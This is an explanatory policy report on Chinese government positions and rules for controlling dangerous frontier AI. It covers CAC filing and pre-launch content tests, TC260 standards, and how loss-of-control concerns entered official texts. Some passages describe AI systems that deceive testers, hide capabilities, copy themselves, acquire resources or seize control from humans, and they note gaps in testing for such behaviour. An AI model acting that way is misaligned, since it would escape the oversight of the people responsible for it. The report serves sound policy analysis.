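# Chinese government positions on controls for dangerous frontier AI models

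## Who makes AI policy in China and how much weight their words carry

Chinese government positions on controls for dangerous AI models appear in leaders' speeches, Party decisions, ministry documents, technical standards and a smaller set of binding rules. Since 2023, officials and state-linked experts have warned with growing force that the most capable models could escape human control or give attackers dangerous abilities. When researchers at the American developer Anthropic voiced similar fears in 2026, The Straits Times reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks. A scientist's warning, a ministry's plan and an enforceable rule can use nearly the same words, which makes it harder to establish what those preparations require of developers.

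A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In a cyberattack, such a model finds and exploits software flaws, or helps a person do so who could not have done it alone. In biological or chemical misuse, it helps someone make a pathogen or a poison. Loss of control (失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chinese documents use the term for anything from a misbehaving AI agent (a system that plans and carries out tasks with tools such as a browser) to a threat to human survival.

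In April 2026, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, signed a joint statement with Chinese and foreign colleagues at a meeting in London. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories warned that on current trends, AI could give non-state groups with limited technical skill some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year.

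### The Party, the regulators and the legislature

The Communist Party holds political power and directs the ministries through its own commissions and through Party committees inside each organisation. The China analyst Matt Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that the ministries, the internet regulator and the planning agency have issued almost all of China's AI regulations. The bodies above them give direction and approval but rarely work out the details.

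The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has been the lead author and enforcer of the binding AI rules. It is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace now chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which puts it close to the top leadership. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. These Party ties explain why the CAC concentrated for most of its time as AI regulator on "content security", meaning the political risk in what models write. Sheehan dates the CAC's wider interest in cyberattacks, psychological harm and agents to roughly the past two years.

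The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though nobody announced this and outsiders do not know how the coordination works. Since mid-2023 the NDRC has been the second signatory of key regulations, after the CAC, which is one visible sign of this role. It also leads the national plan to spread AI through the economy, so it has a large stake in fast adoption even as it reconciles the ministries' views on AI risk.

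Other ministries hold narrower pieces:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signs the CAC's rules and supplies much of the technical work behind them. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests models and helps to write standards.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is heading and funds major projects. Since a reorganisation in 2023 it has had little direct part in regulation.
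- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs runs AI diplomacy through its arms control department. Asia Society judges that it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the others.
- The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities.

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws, while the State Council, China's cabinet, runs the government beneath them. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, handles most of the technical detail under the CAC's guidance. It writes AI safety standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and recommended measures that reached its third edition in September 2026.

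None of these bodies has both the skill to judge a frontier model's dangers and clear authority to act on that judgement. The CAC can keep a service off the market, although its expertise comes from content control. The technical institutes can run the tests but do not set national-security priorities. Asia Society found in mid-2026 that Beijing had no evaluator of frontier risk with proper authority, and that Washington had a similar gap.

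### CnAISDA, the network that stands in for a safety institute

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023. A year later, the United States was preparing the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. By Sheehan's account, foreign contacts told the Chinese side that China would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese experts who already worried about catastrophic risks pressed the government to create one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of existing organisations that debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that this design spared the government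 from choosing among the competing bodies.

*Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (Institute for AI International Governance, 2026) lists the network's founders as Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT, and CCID, a think tank under MIIT. The network is centred on Tsinghua, where it has its address and telephone number. The policy scholar Xue Lan, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Yao, who all helped build the network, are also at Tsinghua.

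CnAISDA describes itself as representing China, but its legal status is less clear. Singer and colleagues found its leaders' claim of government backing credible but could not determine the exact relationship, and Sheehan heard that the network is under the NDRC without formally being part of the government. It does not test models, although several members do. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says it has leading experts but faces real obstacles to turning their ambition into influence. CnAISDA's statements therefore carry weight because of the considerable standing of the people behind them, but they do not bind any regulator.

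### Which documents bind a company

Under the National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), laws override administrative regulations, which override departmental rules. Standards have their own statute, the National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (Standardization Law, 2017). Companies must follow mandatory standards, but the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. According to China Justice Observer's *Standardization Law*, nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails a mandatory standard.

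| Instrument | Who issues it | Does it bind a company? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Yes | Whatever the law provides, including large fines |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, over the premier's signature | Yes | Fines and other penalties, within the limits of the law |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or the CAC, over its head's signature | Yes | Those of a higher law, or small fines of its own |
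| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State standards authorities | Yes | Exclusion from the market |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | State standards authorities; TC260 drafts those on AI safety | Only if a law, regulator or contract makes it a condition | None of its own |
| Framework | TC260 | No | None |

The consequences of breaking binding rules vary widely. The amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes a new article on AI, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). The new maximum fine for breaching general cybersecurity duties is 10 million yuan (about $1.41 million) for operators of critical information infrastructure and 2 million yuan (about $282,000) for other companies, according to DLA Piper's *China amendments to cybersecurity law effective 1 January 2026* (2025).

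A ministry without such a law can do much less. Under the State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on administrative penalties, a departmental rule may set a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, about $14,100 at DLA Piper's rate. The cap rises to 200,000 yuan for violations that involve life, health or financial security and have caused harm. Higher fines need the State Council's approval. Policy documents below the rank of a rule may not set penalties. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步规范和监督罚款设定与实施的指导意见* (2024) also bars a rule from adding a fine where a law already punishes the violation without one. A ministry may not use a rule to create new duties for companies without some basis in a law or a State Council act.

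A strict regime for frontier models, with fines large enough to matter to a large developer, therefore needs a new law or regulation, a basis in an existing statute, or the State Council's express consent. So far regulators have mostly relied on existing statutes. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which targeted rules for particular technologies rest on the existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Public AI services must also register with the CAC before launch, a process known as filing (备案), which may give the CAC more leverage over a company than any fine.

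Drafts and frameworks are easy to overrate. Even a detailed draft has no legal force. The Standing Committee normally publishes a bill for at least 30 days of comment after first discussing it, and can drop a bill that stalls for two years. A framework has no legal force either, but it may show where binding requirements are heading. Sheehan reports that the risk list in the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework now serves as the plan for new batches of technical standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* interprets the annual editions as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without rushing out new binding law.

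### Whose view a statement expresses

A statement does not legally bind developers, even when Xi Jinping makes it, but it matters because lower-level officials take their priorities from it. No law ranks statements the way the Legislation Law ranks rules, so any ranking is a rough convention, but the differences in weight are large enough to make one useful.

Xi's speeches and the formal decisions of the Party's Central Committee carry the most weight. Speeches usually show changes in Xi's thinking sooner, but decisions tend to be a better guide to future rules because the Central Committee adopts them collectively and ministries then have to turn them into plans.

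A signed article by a minister carries the next most weight. It shows what one ministry wants, but it may also be a bid for a larger role, since several agencies compete over AI. Party editors approve the essays in *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal, but an essay's weight depends heavily on who wrote it, since the journal prints Xi's speeches as well as pieces by officials and scholars. A commentary in state media is weaker evidence still. It shows a line that the Party is content for the public to hear, but often little about what any agency will do.

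An adviser's personal view carries the least weight, however famous the adviser, though how much less is debatable. According to Geopolitechs, much of the academic debate on AI governance has had limited influence on actual policymaking. Singer and colleagues, however, stress that Chinese academics are often the main people bringing policy ideas to the leadership. Both can be right if advisers supply many more ideas than the leadership adopts. In that case, advisers' views are decent evidence of what officials are hearing but poor evidence of what they have decided.

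Two statements from July 2024 show why readers should not combine claims made at different levels. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The same month, the Central Committee's Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision did not specify which AI risks the system was for, and it placed the goal among public safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity, so it is not evidence that China feared extinction and had ordered supervision to prevent it. The official explainer covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. Singer and colleagues found a call for research on "frontier safety technology" in a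 follow-up article by a senior Jiangsu Province official in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper.

### One word for safety and security

The Plenum's phrase is also ambiguous because 安全 (*anquan*), translated there as "safety", means protection from both accidents and enemies. In official use it extends to political stability and control of content. Chinese writers add another word when they need to be specific, as in 网络安全 (cybersecurity) or 数据安全 (data security), but 人工智能安全 can mean "AI safety" or "AI security", and often the author has no reason to choose.

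安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", and a translator's choice between them can change what a text appears to be about. In Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the word appears both in the name of TC260, which English writers call a cybersecurity committee, and in the title of the committee's framework, which they call a safety framework. One sentence of CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) compares AI 安全 with network 安全 and data 安全, using the same word throughout where English would switch from "safety" to "security". The newsletter ChinAI avoids the choice in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* by writing "Safety/Security".

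CnAISDA's English name now puts safety before development, though an earlier version followed the Chinese order, with development first. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) gives the Chinese name, which translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The earlier English version appears in the Institute for AI International Governance's launch notice, *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

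The most serious misreadings concern tests. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers of public services to carry out an 安全 assessment, whose main purpose, according to Singer and colleagues, is to prevent politically sensitive output. English readers who see this translated as "safety assessment" may think it checks whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons.

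## Registration and pre-launch tests for public AI services, 2022 to 2025

China's first binding controls on AI came out of its internet rules, which govern what online services show the public. Between 2022 and 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) turned these rules into a check that chatbots must pass before launch. This check was the closest thing China had to a control on the release of new models, so it is a useful starting point for considering how Beijing might control more dangerous ones.

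### From news feeds to chatbots

In 2022 the CAC, the public security and industry ministries and the market regulator issued joint rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, videos or products a user sees. Any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people had to file its algorithm with the CAC. Guangzhou's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, quotes the article that created this duty. Companies had to report their name, algorithm type, field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service, so the CAC learned about products that were already running.

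Rules on synthetic media followed in 2023, bringing generated and altered content into the same filing system and requiring companies to display their filing numbers. App stores soon helped enforce them. On 31 July 2023, a leading store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, according to lawyers at the firm Han Kun in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The store told developers that their apps lacked the permits needed to operate in China and referred them to the synthetic-media rules.

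### The Interim Measures and their exemption

By then the CAC and six other government bodies had issued a regulation for chatbots and image generators, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. They published it on 10 July 2023, three months after a first draft, and it took effect on 15 August. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has an English text titled *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

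The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through a programming interface (API). Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and keep out illegal content, such as incitement to subvert the state. They must also prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and personal rights, and take steps to make answers more accurate. A provider that finds illegal content must stop the output, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If it finds a user breaking the law through its service, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep the records and report the case. This would apply to someone using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack, but only after the provider noticed.

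Article 17, the most important provision here, requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. Regulators read this phrase broadly. According to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, it covers all the usual chatbots and image generators.

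Penalties come from existing statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law, which has carried higher fines since January 2026. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or if the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Regulators can also demand explanations of a model's training data and algorithms during inspections, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

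Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. Han Kun (2023) reads this as excluding research and internal applications. A developer can therefore train a frontier model of any ability, test it, and use it on the company's own code and research without filing anything under the Measures. Loss of control could happen at any of those stages. A Chinese company that serves only users abroad also seems to be exempt. The Measures do not mention releasing a model's parameters for download, so it is unclear how they treat a developer that publishes an open-weight model (one that anyone can download, run and modify) but runs no service of its own.

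### One chatbot's way through the filing

Suppose that a company in Guangzhou has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public in the summer of 2024. It begins by notifying the provincial office of the CAC and collecting the filing form. It then assembles a thick file, which includes:

- a description of the model, its training data and its content review
- a safety assessment report
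- the user agreement and privacy policy
- the rules that its data labellers follow
- its list of blocked keywords and its test questions

The Guangzhou guide also calls for two kinds of test account, one with the company's extra content filters and one without. The second lets officials question the model almost directly and may be the most useful part of the filing.

The Measures give the company little help with the assessment report. Their clauses are abstract, as Bit Wise points out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, and call for things like "effective measures" to improve accuracy. TC260 supplied the detail in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

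The company first samples each source of training data before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not use that source. It samples the data again after collection and may not train on it if it exceeds the same limit. People then check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the finished collection, and at least 96% must be clean. The company also uses keyword searches and classifiers (models that sort content into categories) to check a sample of at least a tenth of the collection, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

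"Clean" means free of 31 listed risks:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, sex or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, leaking trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
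| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or automatic control |

The company then tests the model's answers, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The bank must include at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company has some freedom in choosing the rest. It checks the answers in three ways, by human review, by keyword and by classifier, each time using at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions. At least 90% of the answers must pass each check. The test applies to the model's raw output, so a company cannot use a filter to help a model pass.

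The last two tests measure refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, then draws a sample of at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company cannot pass by training its chatbot to refuse every political question.

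The Chinese text of TC260-003 uses 应 ("shall") for the pass rates, but 宜 ("should") for the sizes of the question banks, the minimum of 10,000 blocked keywords and the weekly updates to those keywords. Only the "shall" clauses count towards the assessment report's overall conclusion. A company may report that it falls short of a clause if it explains why, and TC260-003 leaves the regulator to decide what is good enough. If the company does its own assessment, three responsible people, including its legal representative, must sign the report.

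The company now hands over the file and the test accounts. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model themselves. If they have objections, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model to address their comments, then resubmits. Once satisfied, the officials pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents again and carries out its own technical review. The company receives a filing number if the application succeeds and has to start the filing again if it doesn't.

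A company that only builds an app on someone else's filed model goes through a lighter procedure called registration (登记). It registers with the local CAC office and does not have to submit a safety assessment report.

Scholars cited by ChinaTalk disagree about whether these requirements amount to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, who studies Chinese regulation, cites lawyers who say many companies now only have to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan found that regulators treated registration more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. They may disagree partly because there are two routes. An app built on a filed model faces little more than registration, but for a company with its own new model, Sheehan's description fits the Guangzhou procedure better. ChinaTalk also found that the older algorithm filing was largely a formality,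 while the authorities directly tested large models over several rounds.

### What the 2025 national standard changed

TC260's document was not formally a national standard, but its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, is. The state standards authorities issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. A comparison of the TC260 text with CSET's translation of the new standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), shows that the new standard kept the list of 31 risks almost word for word and left every pass rate and minimum question bank size unchanged, while revising other parts of the text.

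| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of training data | At least 4,000 items and 10% of the whole collection | At least 4,000 items and 10% for each type of data, such as text or images |
| Question banks | Cover the listed risks | Must also cover every language and type of content that the service offers |
| Checks on answers | People, keywords and classifiers, 1,000 questions each | People and technical tools, 1,000 questions each |
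| Users who keep entering banned content | Action after three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and publishes its own limits |
| Models from other companies | Provider must use a filed model | No such clause |
| Supply chain for chips and software | Provider must assess it | No such clause |
| Hidden backdoors in the model | No such clause | Regular checks and repairs |
| Models that run on a phone or other device | No such clause | Official activation, a safety module and updates |
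| Long-term risks | One sentence | No such clause |

GB/T 45654-2025 also made parts of the tests less binding than they were in TC260-003. TC260-003 put its list of risks in a normative appendix, which made the list part of the requirements. The Chinese text of GB/T 45654-2025 puts both the list and the detailed test methods in appendices marked 资料性 ("for reference"). The main text still includes the 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers, but not the refusal rates.

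The standard is only recommended, but the drafters wrote in its introduction that it supports filing management, so a company that wants a filing number can hardly treat it as optional. The translators at CSET were less sure that this was true of the stricter clauses, because competition is fierce and Chinese companies release new models quickly. Several of those companies helped draft the standard, including DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei.

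### A test of content

Nearly all the listed risks concern the text a model might produce or the rights that text might infringe. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), a translation of the May 2024 draft of the national standard, describes the standard's main concern as content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. This is fair, although the category is broad and includes pornography, bullying and copyright infringement as well as criticism of the Party.

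Help with weapons could arguably fall under some of the headings, such as endangering national security or "other content prohibited by laws", so a careful company might include questions about nerve agents in its bank. Neither document requires this, and a company could meet the minimum of 50 questions on national security by asking only about territorial disputes.

Even if the test included questions about dangers such as making a pathogen, a 90% pass mark would be too low for them. A model could pass a 1,000-question test with banned material in 100 of its answers. That may be tolerable for rude or biased remarks, which each do limited damage, but one correct and complete answer about making a pathogen could be enough to cause a disaster.

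Other dangers do not show up in single answers. Testers have to give a model tools and a practice target to see whether it can carry out a cyberattack. To test for deception, they compare how a model behaves when it seems to be under observation with how it behaves otherwise. Autonomy (the ability to continue a long task without human help) shows only over many steps. Neither TC260-003 nor the national standard contains a test of this kind.

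Both documents have clauses on cyberattacks, which direct providers to guard against malicious inputs, audit their software for flaws and keep the training system separate from the one that serves users. These measures protect the model from attackers but do not measure the model's ability to attack other computers.

### The sentence on long-term risks

TC260 once addressed the dangers that worry frontier-safety researchers, in Chapter 4 of TC260-003. The chapter says that providers "shall pay close attention to the long-term risks" of generative AI. It tells them to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the possible use of generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

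The sentence does not appear in the general provisions of the October 2023 draft, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). TC260 added it to the final text of February 2024. It is absent from the draft national standard released on 17 May 2024 and from the April 2025 version.

The sentence was also less binding than its wording suggests. The Chinese original uses 应, the same "shall" that makes the pass rates compulsory, but the safety assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8, and the sentence is in Chapter 4. No company had to report on it, no test measured compliance, and no threshold defined when a provider should act, so a provider could have met every assessed requirement without asking whether its model could copy itself.

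The May 2024 draft gives no reason for the deletion. One plausible explanation is that a national standard works best when an assessor can check each clause, and "exercise caution" is hard to check. Chinese standards officials dropped the sentence rather than adding a test for it, and the binding filing system has had no equivalent since. This does not show that they had stopped caring about such risks.

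### How many services have filed

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes running totals. According to its notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026, and another 955 apps or functions had gone through the lighter registration.

| Date | Services filed | Apps or functions registered |
|---|---|---|
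| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Regulators cleared 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, up from 446 in the whole of 2025. The latest batch included three services that run on phones and one designed to interact like a person. The figures for 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and those for August from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

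These figures count services, so they are a poor guide to the number of separate models, hardly any of which can be at the frontier. The notice does not give the number of applications that failed or were returned for changes, which would be a better measure of how strict the registration process is.

In the first stage of a 2026 enforcement campaign, the CAC dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is several times the number of services and apps that had ever filed or registered. The violations may have been of many kinds, and some of the products may not have needed to file. Still, the figure suggests that many AI products reach the Chinese public without close inspection, though a large developer with a well-known chatbot would find it much harder to avoid.

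### Could the gate stop a dangerous model?

China arguably already has many of the powers and procedures it would need for a wider check. Before a model's public launch, officials can question it without its filters, send it back for changes and delay the launch indefinitely. Companies must reassess their models after important updates. Hundreds of services have been through the process, so officials and companies know how it works. A government starting from nothing would have to create the powers, the forms and the habit of compliance all at once.

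Regulators might not need a new law to extend the test. The Interim Measures require an 安全 (safety or security) assessment but leave its contents to be set by TC260. The committee could fairly quickly add questions about weapons and require a near-perfect pass rate on them. It could then add dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful. Companies could use some of what they have already learned, since the methods that teach a model to refuse one kind of request also work to some extent for others.

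The opposing argument is that years of filing have given regulators and companies the wrong skills. Companies maintain keyword lists, write questions about history and politics, and train models to give acceptable answers, which officials learn to judge. This work does not teach anyone to run a simulated cyberattack or to notice that a model is hiding what it can do. A filing number may also falsely reassure managers or ministers who do not know what the assessment covered.

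Critics can also object to the timing of the tests. Even better tests would begin only when a company wanted to open a service to the public, so a model used only inside the laboratory would remain exempt. The duty to file depends on influence over public opinion, which has no fixed relation to how dangerous a model is. A modest chatbot for teenagers has to file, while a far more capable system that writes code for its own developer does not. To close that gap, regulators would have to change the scope of the Measures or add a separate duty, such as the licence for certain kinds of AI that some Chinese law drafters have proposed.

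Both cases are partly right. The CAC's powers over public launches look real and would transfer well to other risks. Its skills would transfer much less well, and it would probably have to rely on the technical institutes and laboratories that already help TC260 write its standards. Regulators have prioritized content control because they built the system for that purpose. The history of the national standard suggests that this will not change by itself. In the fourteen months between its two texts, TC260 added checks for backdoors and rules for phones, but it did not turn its warning about self-replication and weapons into a test that a company could fail.

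## How loss of control entered official documents, 2023 to 2025

While TC260 was leaving self-replication and weapons out of the national standard for chatbots, the idea that AI might escape human control was spreading through other official documents. Diplomats raised it in 2023, TC260 described such a scenario in 2024, and by 2025 senior leaders were talking about brakes and emergency response. These documents name dangers but seldom specify who should test a model, report an incident, license a developer or stop a system, and none of them binds companies.

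### Three texts for foreign audiences, 2023

In July 2023 Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a debate on AI. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Council that ethical rules should keep the technology from "running away from us like a wild horse". According to the verbatim record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2023), Zhang wanted countries to set up systems for risk warning and response, evaluate AI throughout its life cycle, and ensure that people could "press the pause button at critical moments". He also said leading companies should make clear who was responsible for what and avoid technologies that might do serious harm.

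The pause button was a striking proposal for 2023, but Zhang did not say who would control it, what counted as a critical moment, or whether it would stop a model's training or only its use. Zhang mentioned risks beyond human control in the same sentence as machines that kill autonomously, and so may have had weapons in mind at least as much as runaway research models. Later in the speech, Zhang attacked "certain developed countries" for building exclusive clubs and obstructing the technological development of others.

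Xi Jinping launched a fuller statement, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing that October, the day after Washington tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips. The English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the risks briefly and in general terms, saying that AI brings "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and that terrorists and criminal groups may misuse it. The proposed measures are slightly more specific. Developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. Countries should promote testing based on levels of risk, along with graded management, which means matching the strictness of the rules to the danger.

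The Initiative does not include Zhang's pause button or any duty to report an incident or obtain a licence. It also calls for making AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms", without explaining how this fits with permanent human control, given that nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the parameters.

China's diplomats then had the Initiative circulated as a UN General Assembly document, as requested in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023). At a TC260 meeting in early November, Gao Lin, who ran the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, proposed using it as a guiding framework for developing domestic standards, according to SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert in China.

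The same week, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain hosted. It was the most explicit description of frontier risk that the Chinese government had yet endorsed. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional. It described problems of control that arise when a model does not follow human intent, and it singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also said that companies developing frontier models have a particularly strong responsibility to test them.

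China's signature on the declaration is weaker evidence of its government's thinking than a text Beijing wrote alone would be, because the British hosts led the drafting and Beijing had diplomatic reasons to attend. China's representative was a vice minister of science and technology, not a senior leader. The declaration created no inspections or penalties. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release.

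### The Third Plenum and its missing details, July 2024

In July 2024, the Third Plenum set the goal of creating an AI safety supervision system. This implies that some authority will oversee developers, which goes further than asking them to behave responsibly. But the Central Committee did not name the authority or say which AI systems it would cover. It also set no separate deadline for this goal, though the Party intends to complete all the reforms in the plenum's decision by 2029.

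The phrase allowed officials and think tanks to work on the subject, and some of them interpreted it as meaning something quite far from runaway AI. In December 2024 a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has close ties to the security authorities, published an essay that called AI safety a "key area of work for the next five years" because of the plenum. According to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, the risks in the essay include deepfakes, AI-driven cyberattacks, disruption of society, and China developing the technology more slowly than other countries. The researcher acknowledged that scientific innovations could trigger catastrophes and recommended preventing misuse in areas such as biological and nuclear weapons, but did not explicitly discuss loss of control.

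In February 2025, leaders followed the plenum's classification at a Politburo study session on "constructing a safer China", where Xi placed AI under public security, alongside disaster prevention, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. They also favoured acting before harm occurred. That month, a revised national emergency plan listed AI among the risks to monitor. AI safety was now part of the system that handles epidemics and industrial accidents, but neither text specified what makes a model dangerous.

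### Framework 1.0 describes a struggle for control, September 2024

The loss-of-control scenario came from the technical side of the state. On 9 September 2024, TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, now known as Framework 1.0. The framework describes risks of AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future", including systems that acquire outside resources on their own, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans".

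The Straits Times considers this China's first explicit scenario of future loss of control. TC260's February 2024 requirements for chatbots had already mentioned deception, self-replication and self-modification, but only as abilities to be cautious about. The framework added what an AI might do with those abilities. The official English version is slightly stronger than the Chinese. It states that "there is a risk" of these things, while in the original, according to the newspaper, TC260 wrote that they could not be ruled out.

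TC260 listed the scenario under "ethical risks", after discrimination and changes to the social order. A table at the end of the framework pairs each risk with technical countermeasures. The only one for uncontrollable AI is that AI used in government departments, critical infrastructure and other key sectors should have efficient emergency controls. Those controls might help if a system running a power grid went wrong, but they would do nothing about a model that had copied itself onto rented servers abroad, which is much closer to the scenario TC260 had described.

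The framework also treats misuse unevenly. It warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to design or make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends keeping sensitive data on such weapons out of training, tracing how customers use a system, and removing features that people might abuse. These measures fit the danger fairly well. For AI-enabled cyberattacks, however, the table lists a measure that protects a model from tampering, which would not stop a criminal from using an intact model to attack someone else.

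Elsewhere in the framework are more general measures that could apply to a frontier model:

- **Testing.** Developers should run regular safety tests, including in sandboxes (isolated computer environments), and write detailed reports.
- **Reporting.** Companies that offer AI services should promptly report safety incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities.
- **Registration.** Systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" pass a certain threshold should be registered and have safeguards from design to maintenance.
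- **Stopping.** Providers should reserve the right in their contracts to end a service if they detect misuse, and developers should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version.

The registration proposal is the most interesting of these because it would apply to systems above a capability threshold. Unlike the CAC's filing requirement, it could cover a powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. But TC260 did not give a figure for the threshold or name a registrar.

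In January 2025 TC260 circulated a draft plan that listed 24 current and future standards, including new ones on loss of control, risk assessment, agents and safety testing. According to Concordia AI, one proposed guide would cover "guardrails" against loss of control, though it was unclear whether anybody had started writing it.

### Brakes at Davos and early warning in Beijing, January to April 2025

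Ding Xuexiang raised the subject at a higher political level on 21 January 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He was executive vice-premier, head of the Party's science and technology commission and one of the seven members of the Party's top leadership body. According to Concordia AI, he told the audience that a driver on a highway can speed up with confidence only if the brakes work.

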